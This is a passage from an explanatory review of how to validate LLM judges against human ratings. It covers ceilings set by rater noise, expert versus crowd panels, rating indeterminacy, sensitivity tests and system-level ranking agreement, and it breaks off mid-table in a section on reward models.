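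The reported "human upper bound" for the scaled ratings of chat replies in JUDGE-BENCH is 0.56. The raters' alpha on those ratings is 0.08. If we use that alpha as R and assume three raters, the ceiling is about 0.45, well below the reported bound.

### Estimating the ceiling from real ratings

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of raters. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops that assumption and lets people disagree more about some items than others. The estimate is

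ρ-Perfect = √( (V − N) / V )

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N is the average of s² / m over all items, where s² is the variance of one item's ratings and m is the number of ratings it has. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

If the estimate is right, its square should equal the correlation between two separate panels that rate the same items. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that two panels had rated, and so split the raters of four datasets in half. On three datasets, covering speech, movies and music, the squared estimate from one half was within 0.01 of the correlation between the halves. On the fourth, a set of speech clips called SOMOS, the squared estimate was 0.26 and the correlation was 0.30. An older method that repeatedly draws half the raters gave 0.72 for SOMOS, which is far too high.

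The formula relies on raters' errors being independent. Cumlin's check of this gave values below 10⁻¹⁸ on all four datasets. A real measurement wouldn't be that close to zero, so the calculation probably forces the result. Splitting one panel also can't reveal a mistake that everyone in it makes. If all the raters favored louder recordings, for example, loudness would count as true quality. The ceiling also can't show whether two consistent panels measure different things. This possibility matters for judges like Narayanan's, which tracked experts' ratings of summaries far better than crowdworkers'.

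Cumlin used the estimate to examine DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Five people had rated each of 2,500 clips.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 56% |

If the model had reached 92% of the ceiling on clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation there would have been 0.64. Less reliable ratings therefore explain about half of the drop from 0.87 to 0.39, and the model's errors explain the rest.

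Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the same ceiling and add a lower limit on error. Even a perfect judge's mean squared error can't be expected to fall below the average variance of people's votes on an item, divided by the number of votes per item. They assume that votes are independent and that their average approaches the item's true quality as more people vote. Across 18 tests of speech, images and video, the ceilings on correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with the lowest in a test that averaged 3.5 votes per item.

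Many datasets include only average ratings. For these, Pieper and Voran estimate the variance of the votes with a simple model. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item of quality Y has a vote variance of (Y − 1)(5 − Y) / 4, which is largest in the middle of the scale and zero at the ends, where everyone has to give the same rating. In the 18 tests, ceilings from this model were within about 0.02 of those from the actual votes.

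Most of those ceilings are high partly because Pieper and Voran chose tests with material at every level from bad to excellent. SOMOS has about 18 ratings per clip, but by the Spearman-Brown formula its ceiling is only about 0.66, presumably because its clips are closer in quality. The ceiling could also be low, even with many careful raters, when a judge compares answers that all come from one strong model.

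Both ceilings apply to Pearson correlations on new items. A judge can exceed them occasionally by chance, or consistently on its training data by memorizing the noise in the labels.

### Judges that seem to outperform people

Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with a human panel's majority label, then compare that with how well the people agree with one another. When the judge's figure is higher, the judge seems to outperform people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, argue that items on which people disagree can create this impression. One of their tests used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Five people had labeled each pair by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, and Claude 3 Sonnet was the judge. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

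| Items | Share | People with one another | Judge with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Sonnet is ahead only on items where people disagree, and even a judge that labeled at random would benefit from that disagreement. If two people give different answers to a yes/no question, a coin flip will always match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement separately for each level of human consensus.

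On items where all five people agreed, Sonnet gave a different label 11% of the time. Running it again would rarely have helped, because its repeated labels across the whole set agreed at an alpha of 0.96.

Similarly, on MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 40 of 51 unanimous comparisons and 39 of 59 disputed ones, for the three pairs of chatbots that Elangovan and colleagues examined. A high overall score on disputed material can therefore hide errors on questions people find easy.

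He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much of the apparent advantage would survive a fairer comparison. They used three software-engineering benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each with three ratings for adequacy, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, which six people rated for how well they explain what changed and why
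- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability

For each benchmark, they took the judge that had done best in the original study. These were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large.

The usual comparison takes people's alpha with one another and subtracts the judge's alpha with the panel's median rating. He et al. call the difference the raw gap. It is unfair to people, because a median is less noisy than one person's ratings. For the matched gap, they hold out one rater at a time, measure that person's agreement with the median of the others, and subtract the judge's alpha from that figure. The judge still has a slight advantage, because it is compared with a median that includes one more person.

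The table gives both human baselines, followed by each judge's alpha with the panel's median.

| Ratings | People with one another | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
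| Python summaries, adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages, what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

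In the raw comparison, the original judges score higher than people on readability and on why a change was made. They don't score higher on any criterion in the matched comparison, although their lower score on readability could be due to chance.

The three newer models were no better overall than the original judges. This result may understate the newer models' ability, because He and colleagues reused prompts that the original studies had chosen for older models. Alpha also counts a constant offset as disagreement, so a judge that is merely stricter than the raters about conciseness can score close to zero.

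Two systems in which several agents discuss or combine their ratings had mixed results. CodeVisionary matched the held-out person on conciseness and scored 0.52 on readability, while SE-Jury scored below zero on conciseness.

On the half of the commit messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's alpha for "why" was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people. Most of that lead arose because GPT-4 was compared with the median of people's ratings, while people were compared with one another individually. A held-out person who was also compared with a median reached 0.57. When three raters picked out the disputed messages and the other three supplied the ratings, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

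He and colleagues put a person in the judge's role on disputed code summaries. They held out one of the three raters, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as if that person were the judge. The held-out rater "outperformed" the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. On adequacy, however, GPT-4-turbo kept a large lead even in this matched comparison, scoring 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out rater scored about zero.

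The lead comes from how the items were chosen. Suppose a summary deserves a 3, but its two raters give it a 2 and a 4. Their disagreement puts it in the disputed group. A third person who gives it a 3 is only one point from each of them, while they are two points from each other. The third rating looks unusually good because the summary was selected for the first two raters' errors, not the third's.

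Selection distorts the unanimous group in the opposite direction. The human alpha for that group is 1.00 because the researchers kept only items on which everyone agreed, and another rater might have disagreed. When He and colleagues left each rater out of the selection in turn, the omitted rater's alpha on the high-consensus commit messages was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures. Selection probably also explains some of the 0.17 gap on Elangovan and colleagues' unanimous items, though five people are less likely to all make the same mistake than one person is to make it.

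He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives disputed items less weight:

HCA = Σ w (d_random − d_judge) / Σ w (d_random − d_human), where w = max(0, d_random − d_human)

For each item, d_human is the average distance between two people's ratings, and d_judge is the average distance between the judge's rating and people's ratings. The random distance, d_random, is for a scorer that ignores the item and draws ratings in the proportions people used overall. The example has three items rated on a five-point scale, with all five ratings equally common overall.

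| People's ratings | d_human | d_random | Weight | Judge's rating | d_judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | – |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. A score of 0 means the judge agrees with people as much as random scoring would, and 1 means it agrees with them as much as they agree with one another. Despite its name, HCA can exceed 1. A judge that gave the first two items a 5 and a 4 would score 1.05, because its 4 on the second item is closer to people's ratings than those ratings are to one another.

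On commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest HCA for "what" (0.79), but QwQ-32B, a smaller model from one of the original studies, had the highest for "why" (0.91). All three newer models did worse than random scoring on the conciseness of Java summaries. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but He and colleagues rightly don't treat this as superhuman. The students disagreed so much about readability that random ratings were almost as close to a student's ratings as other students' were, so the benchmark can barely separate good judges of readability from bad ones.

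### Mistakes, tastes and questions with two right answers

The formulas for ratings treat every disagreement as noise around a true score, but people disagree for different reasons. When comparing the two goldfish poems that Lambert's chatbots wrote, one rater might pick the couplets by clicking the wrong button, another because they like couplets, and a third despite thinking either poem would be a fair choice, and the dataset would record all three choices the same way.

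A rater who misclicked would probably choose differently if asked again, so collecting more labels will average out such mistakes. But a rater who likes couplets would make the same choice every time, and if a quarter of people share that taste, more labels will only measure the 75–25 split more precisely. As the number of raters grows, a judge's highest possible agreement with their majority vote approaches 100%, but its highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen user stays at 75%. To please individual users, a developer would have to know whose taste the judge should predict.

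When tastes differ, it can make more sense to check whether a judge reproduces the spread of people's ratings. Elangovan and colleagues propose grouping items by their median human rating and comparing the distribution of all human ratings in each group with that of the judge's ratings. On the coherence of summaries, Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.49 with people. The comparison showed that it never gave the bottom rating and hardly ever gave the top one, though the median human rating was the top one for over 24% of the summaries. The method can miss errors on particular items, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement.

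Neither approach accounts for a rater who would accept both poems. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that researchers lose this information when they make raters choose one answer. They propose asking each rater for a "response set" of every answer the rater considers reasonable. In an invented example with two comments, raters who would accept either label choose each one half the time.

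| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Comment 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Two comments can receive identical forced-choice labels even if most raters could reasonably call only one of them toxic. A moderator who removes any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic should remove only that one, but can't tell which it is from the forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal raters' response sets, meaning all the answers each rater considers reasonable, only when the task tells raters what to do if several answers seem right, for example by offering "maybe".

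A developer can choose the wrong judge if people and models resolve doubtful cases differently. Suppose people tend to choose "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable, while a judge chooses "toxic". The judge may match people on which labels are reasonable for every comment and still get a low agreement score. Another judge could be worse at identifying the reasonable labels but score higher because it also tends to choose "not toxic" in doubtful cases.

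Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with response sets, and the largest gap was on a task about toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice. Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight by forced choice but was the best judge by response sets.

The toxicity result, however, depends on an assumption. The dataset, Civil Comments, contains only forced choices, and one option was effectively "not toxic or hard to say". In a version of the analysis with five judges, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often the raters who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic". If they never would have, Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter matched people's 61% of the time and Mistral Small's only 6%. If 30% of them would have, Sonnet matched 55%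 and Mistral Small 84%. This is good evidence that the choice of judge can depend on information that forced choices leave out, but weak evidence that Mistral Small was the better judge, because nobody asked the raters which answers they would have accepted.

They also criticize Elangovan and colleagues' comparison of distributions because it too relies on forced choices. In simulations, one rating per item with clear instructions for doubtful cases was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without such instructions. Rater error usually mattered less than how people and judges resolved doubtful cases, because noise in the human labels tends to lower every judge's score without changing their ranking much.

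### Can a low ceiling excuse a poor judge?

One objection to ceilings is that they let researchers blame the raters for a judge's failures. Suppose a judge's correlation with single ratings is 0.30, and those ratings have a reliability of 0.10. The ceiling is 0.32 and the corrected correlation is 0.95, so a judge that looked weak looks almost perfect after the correction. Careless raters would even make the judge look better, because they lower the ceiling.

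The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. With 300 items, the raw correlation of 0.30 is uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so even if the reliability estimate is exact, the corrected correlation could be anywhere between about 0.6 and the maximum of 1. The labels are therefore too noisy to show whether the judge is good.

More human ratings per item would show whether the judge's true correlation is high or low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 36 ratings per item would raise the reliability of the human ratings from 0.10 to 0.80. The judge's raw correlation should then rise to about 0.85 if its true correlation is 0.95, but only to about 0.54 if its true correlation is 0.6. Collecting 36 ratings per item is expensive, but a developer could do it for a subset of items before relying on the judge.

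## Whose labels the judge is compared with

A judge can agree well with one panel of human raters and not at all with another, even when both rated the same texts. Collecting more ratings per item makes the human labels more precise, but it can't show whether the developer asked the right people.

### One judge, two panels

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 articles. Three experts, who had written papers or a thesis about summarization, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the summaries on the same scales, with five workers for each summary. These workers had good approval records, lived in English-speaking countries and earned about $12 an hour.

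The experts' average ratings were almost uncorrelated with the crowdworkers'. For example, one summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

In November 2026, Narayanan compared LLM judges with each panel separately. The judges were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all given the same prompts. The table gives Pearson correlations for the largest model. The last two columns compare one person with the average of the others in the same panel.

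| Quality | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One expert with the others | One crowdworker with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A developer would call this judge fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings. Random clicking can't explain the low agreement with the crowd, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge wasn't missing something that experts could see.

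Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but not with the crowd. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion parameters. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

### Consistent raters can measure the wrong thing

Ratings are reliable if people give similar ratings to the same item, and valid if they measure what the developer wants to measure. The previous section's correction for noisy labels addresses only reliability. On coherence, the correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 but leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03, because the crowd's average ratings were already reliable.

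Narayanan therefore tested whether each panel's ratings could do the job SummEval was built for, which is comparing summarization systems. If a panel notices that some systems write better summaries, its average ratings should differ from system to system. The test measures the share of the variance in ratings that lies between groups:

η² = Σ n_g (x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

Here x is a summary's average rating from the panel, x̄ is the average over all summaries, x̄_g is the average for one system, and n_g is the number of summaries from that system. Grouping by article instead shows how much the ratings depend on the article being summarized. Random ratings would give, on average, a value of (groups − 1) / (summaries − 1), which is 15/1,599, or 0.009, for systems and 99/1,599, or 0.062, for articles.

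| Ratings | Share between systems | Share between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's ratings depended somewhat on the article but had no detectable connection to the system that wrote the summary. A developer could not use them to find the best system, no matter how many crowdworkers took part.

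Ratings can pass this test without being valid. The systems also differed in summary length, and the share for length (on a log scale) was 0.34. A panel that rated only length would therefore do better on the test than the experts, whose average share was 0.27.

By Narayanan's estimates, about 83% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average ratings was consistent among them, but the article and the summarization system together account for at most 17% of the variance. Roughly two-thirds must therefore come from something about individual summaries that affected the crowdworkers' ratings but not the experts' or the judge's. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary color all four ratings. That can't be the main reason they disagreed with the experts, because the crowd's overall ratings also had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts'.

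An error in the data could produce the same pattern, though this is speculation. If the dataset paired the crowd's ratings with the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still depend on the article. But those ratings would be unrelated to which system wrote the summary, or to the ratings from the experts and the judges. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing each panel's published alpha, but that would not reveal such an error, because alpha compares only ratings within a panel.

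The panels also followed different procedures. After rating alone, the experts saw one another's scores and reviewed those of their own that were far from the others'. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd's alpha was 0.49, so the experts were less consistent than the crowd before the review. The review probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since it covered only large disagreements, but the study can't separate the effects of expertise and procedure. It also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt for each quality. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test judges, and only SummEval had the separate ratings from two panels that this analysis needs.

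### Judges don't always side with experts

Translation researchers had found a similar split five years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from a 2020 contest and compared the resulting ranking with the official one. For Chinese to English, where crowdworkers had supplied the official ratings, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The crowdworkers ranked a human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the contest's own raters did. The procedures differed here too, since the crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese text.

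Language models also agreed with the researchers' expert labels better than crowdworkers did on 11 of the 14 political-science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues studied. The average alpha was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found the opposite for chat answers, where three open-weight judges agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts. The data came from MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. The judges matched the crowdworkers' majority on 47% to 54% of pairs and the experts' majority on 43% to 47%, with a gap of 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the judge. These figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. With all pairs included, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could have been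 due to chance.

Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences in training, because developers often buy preference data from crowdworkers, but Jha had no way to check this. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a judge that agrees with one panel will agree with another, or predict which panel it will agree with more.

### Changing one property of a text

Another way to test validity is to change a text and see whether the judge's verdict changes. A valid judge should change its verdict when the property it measures changes, and keep it when only something irrelevant changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these abilities sensitivity and invariance. A judge needs both, because it could get perfect invariance by giving every text the same verdict, or perfect sensitivity by reacting to every edit.

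The judges in this study had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made two kinds of edit that should change the verdict. For example, if a claim says that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens its scope, and removing "may" makes it stronger. Other edits changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality, and should not change the verdict.

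Three annotators checked the edits without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept the 246 of 288 scope and strength edits that most annotators agreed had changed the claim as intended. They also kept 96 of the 190 irrelevant edits. Some edits that looked harmless were not, such as padding a sentence with "as is well known", which adds a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

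Each of the seven judges graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cutoff, which they chose separately for each judge so that its invariance was at least 90%.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | To scope | To strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
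| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

On average, the judges ignored almost 95% of the irrelevant edits but also missed more than two-thirds of the relevant ones. They were worst at noticing a removed hedge such as "may", which changed their verdict only 21% of the time. The human annotators agreed equally well about scope and strength edits, so the strength edits don't seem to have been more ambiguous.

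Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but the least repeatable, giving the same grade only 41% of the time when it regraded a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite always repeated its grade but detected fewer of the changes, so choosing between the two by repeatability would have selected the less valid judge.

The sensitivity figures probably understate how sensitive judges are in general. All seven models are small or inexpensive, and a judge could lower its grade slightly without crossing the cutoff. The annotators also saw both versions together, which makes a one-word change much easier to spot than when grading one sentence at a time. The results may overstate the judges' invariance to irrelevant edits, since only three types of these edits passed the human check.

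High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge is measuring the quality of answers. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to predict which of two answers a dataset labeled as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, such a predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes, where random guessing would match half. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time, because the benchmark's designers had tried to keep judges from scoring well by choosing the longer one. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench is well above the surface-feature predictor's, but a judge that reached 67% there might be relying only on surface features.

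### Does low agreement show that the judge is bad?

The usual reasoning from low agreement to a bad judge has four premises:

1. The judge's scores agree poorly with the panel's labels.
2. People in the panel are consistent enough for a good judge to match them.
3. Their labels measure the quality that the developer wants the judge to measure.
4. Each item has one right label, and the judge has the information it needs to find it.

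If all four premises are true, the judge is at fault. This reasoning works for the smallest Qwen model, which reached a correlation of only 0.13 with SummEval's experts, provided the experts are the right people to ask. The experts were consistent, and a larger model with the same prompts reached 0.55. Often, however, only the first premise has been checked.

Careless raters can make a good judge look bad. Suppose raters give yes/no labels, choosing at random 30% of the time and correctly otherwise. A judge that is right on 90% of items will match only 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%, of their labels. This problem would show up as low agreement among the raters. But if they all skim a summary and rate how interesting the story is instead of the summary itself, they will agree with one another, and adding more raters will make a good judge's low score look more certain.

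**Experts with another standard.** Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate SummEval's summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models' alphas with the experts' median rating were between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency, they were −0.42 and −0.11, and the crowd raters' alpha with the experts was also negative, at −0.39.

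The summaries are entirely in lowercase, and the judges' instructions said that a fluent summary has no formatting problems. Haldar and colleagues suggest that this wording contributed to the low scores. SummEval's instructions also mentioned capitalization errors, but the experts evidently didn't penalize them much, since all but two systems averaged above 4.4 out of 5 for fluency. If the judges lowered every score for the missing capitals, they followed the written rule more strictly than the experts did.

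The models' internal activations also contained more information about fluency than their scores did. Haldar and colleagues trained simple predictors, called probes, to estimate the experts' ratings from these activations. For fluency, probes that used a few dozen features of the activations reached alphas of 0.56 and 0.60. This comparison favors the probes, which learned the experts' scale from 1,280 rated summaries and could have learned to recognize particular articles or systems. Still, it suggests that the models and experts disagreed partly about how to turn an assessment into a number. A developer could probably reduce that part of the disagreement by changing the instructions or rescaling the scores, without a more capable judge.

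*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and had a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own criteria, though, answers that followed the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and answers that avoided it averaged about 1.5.

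Without information about the user, the best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose the answer that fitted the user in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. With the user's criteria in the prompt, it chose correctly in 98% to 99%. Most of its errors therefore came from not knowing what the user wanted, and a person who didn't know the user would have the same problem. The higher score slightly overstates the judge's accuracy, because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria.

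Even the 76% probably overstates how well a judge can guess an unknown user's taste. The answers that fitted the user were also rated slightly higher for general quality, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so a judge could often be right by choosing the better answer overall.

Whether information about the user helps a judge depends on its form. Ma and colleagues found that judges became less accurate on average when given a selection of the user's earlier questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned that history into a list of likely criteria. However, the labels in this benchmark come from the written criteria, and the users never chose between the answers.

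### When an expert majority is the wrong target

Experts are the natural choice when spotting a mistake takes training. The professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study, for example, could recognize that a freely worded translation was correct, while less specialized raters tended to prefer literal ones. But beginners are a better panel for judging which of two correct answers a beginner would find easier to follow.

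Whether the judge is compared with experts or crowdworkers affects a noticeable share of labels. MultiPref had 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. On 9.2% of those pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers preferred opposite answers. For a general chatbot, crowdworkers might be closer to its users, although paid raters aren't typical users either.

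Sometimes there is no expert majority to match. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs, so half of the "majority" labels depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, the share of pairs on which the experts and the crowd seemed to prefer opposite answers ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

A majority vote can also hide a reasonable minority view. In Chen and colleagues' study, one of the three annotators thought that describing something more precisely changed what a sentence claimed, and marked 32 of 46 such edits as changes. The other two almost never did. The first annotator was careful, agreeing with the others 88% of the time on the main set of edits, but the instructions didn't say whether extra precision counted as a change. A majority vote would have recorded these edits as leaving the claim unchanged, so Chen and colleagues left that type of edit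 out.

The minority's label can matter more when missing a problem could have serious consequences. If one of three doctors says that a chatbot's medical advice could seriously harm a patient, a developer may want the judge to flag the advice for review even though the other two doctors approved it. A judge that always matched the majority would not flag it.

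## Agreement on single answers and agreement on rankings of models

Most of the studies so far compared judges with people at the item level, one answer at a time. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better needs agreement at the system level, where the judge and people rank the models in the same order. A judge's agreement with people can be weak at the item level and nearly perfect at the system level, because random errors on single answers cancel when scores are averaged. A bias toward one model does not cancel.

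### How errors cancel

Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 60% of prompts and model B's on the other 40%. A judge has an accuracy of 68% and is wrong equally often on both kinds of prompt. It will prefer A on

0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.536

of all prompts. A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 3.6, but A is still ahead. With 2,000 comparisons the standard error is 1.1 points, so the judge will almost certainly put A first. With 100 comparisons it is 5 points, and B will come out ahead about one time in five.

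A developer can overcome this kind of error by buying more verdicts. In this example, about eight of the judge's verdicts carry as much information about which model is better as one human label. At the prices Lambert gives, eight verdicts cost far less than one human label.

More verdicts don't help if the judge likes one model's style. The first three judges in this table have the same accuracy.

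| Judge | Right when people prefer A | Right when people prefer B | Accuracy | Prefers A on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs evenly | 68% | 68% | 68% | 53.6% |
| Likes A's style | 78% | 53% | 68% | 65.6% |
| Likes B's style | 58% | 83% | 68% | 41.6% |
| Errs only against A | 82% | 100% | 89% | 49.2% |

The judge biased toward A's style ranks the models correctly but exaggerates A's lead, while the one biased toward B's style reverses the order. Even the judge with 89% accuracy puts B first. Given enough comparisons, a judge with 55% accuracy would identify the better model if it were equally likely to err whichever model gave the better answer.

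A judge that treats two models alike will rank them correctly if it gives only two grades and is right more often than chance. With three or more grades, it can still rank them wrongly, according to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025). Suppose all of model A's answers deserve a 2, while 60% of model B's deserve a 1 and 40% deserve a 3. A should win, with an average of 2.0 against 1.8. A judge that marks half of all 2s down to 1, whichever model wrote them, lowers A's average to 1.5 and leaves B's at 1.8, so it ranks B first.

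The 60% example also assumes that every prompt has one answer that people prefer. If people instead split 60–40 in favor of A on every prompt, a judge can agree with at most 60% of individual votes, but a judge that always picked A would identify the better model from one comparison.

### The Preference Proxy Evaluations experiment

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured how well the same judges agreed with people on single answers and on rankings of models, then tested which kind of agreement predicted success in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The 20 models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but few other studies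 have measured judges' agreement with people and also trained models with those judges.

With ties left out, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. When Frick and colleagues used each judge's verdicts to rank the 20 models, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.97 for Claude. An ensemble of judges matched 68.6% of the votes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one.

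Two weaker judges show the difference between noise and bias. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, but its ranking correlation was 0.95. A baseline that simply preferred longer answers was more accurate, at 59.8%, but had a ranking correlation of only 0.34. Other judges also had some bias toward longer answers. When users preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o agreed with them only 53% of the time.

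For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the "chosen" answer in a training pair. The "rejected" answer came from a random lower rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes.

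| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking correlation | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
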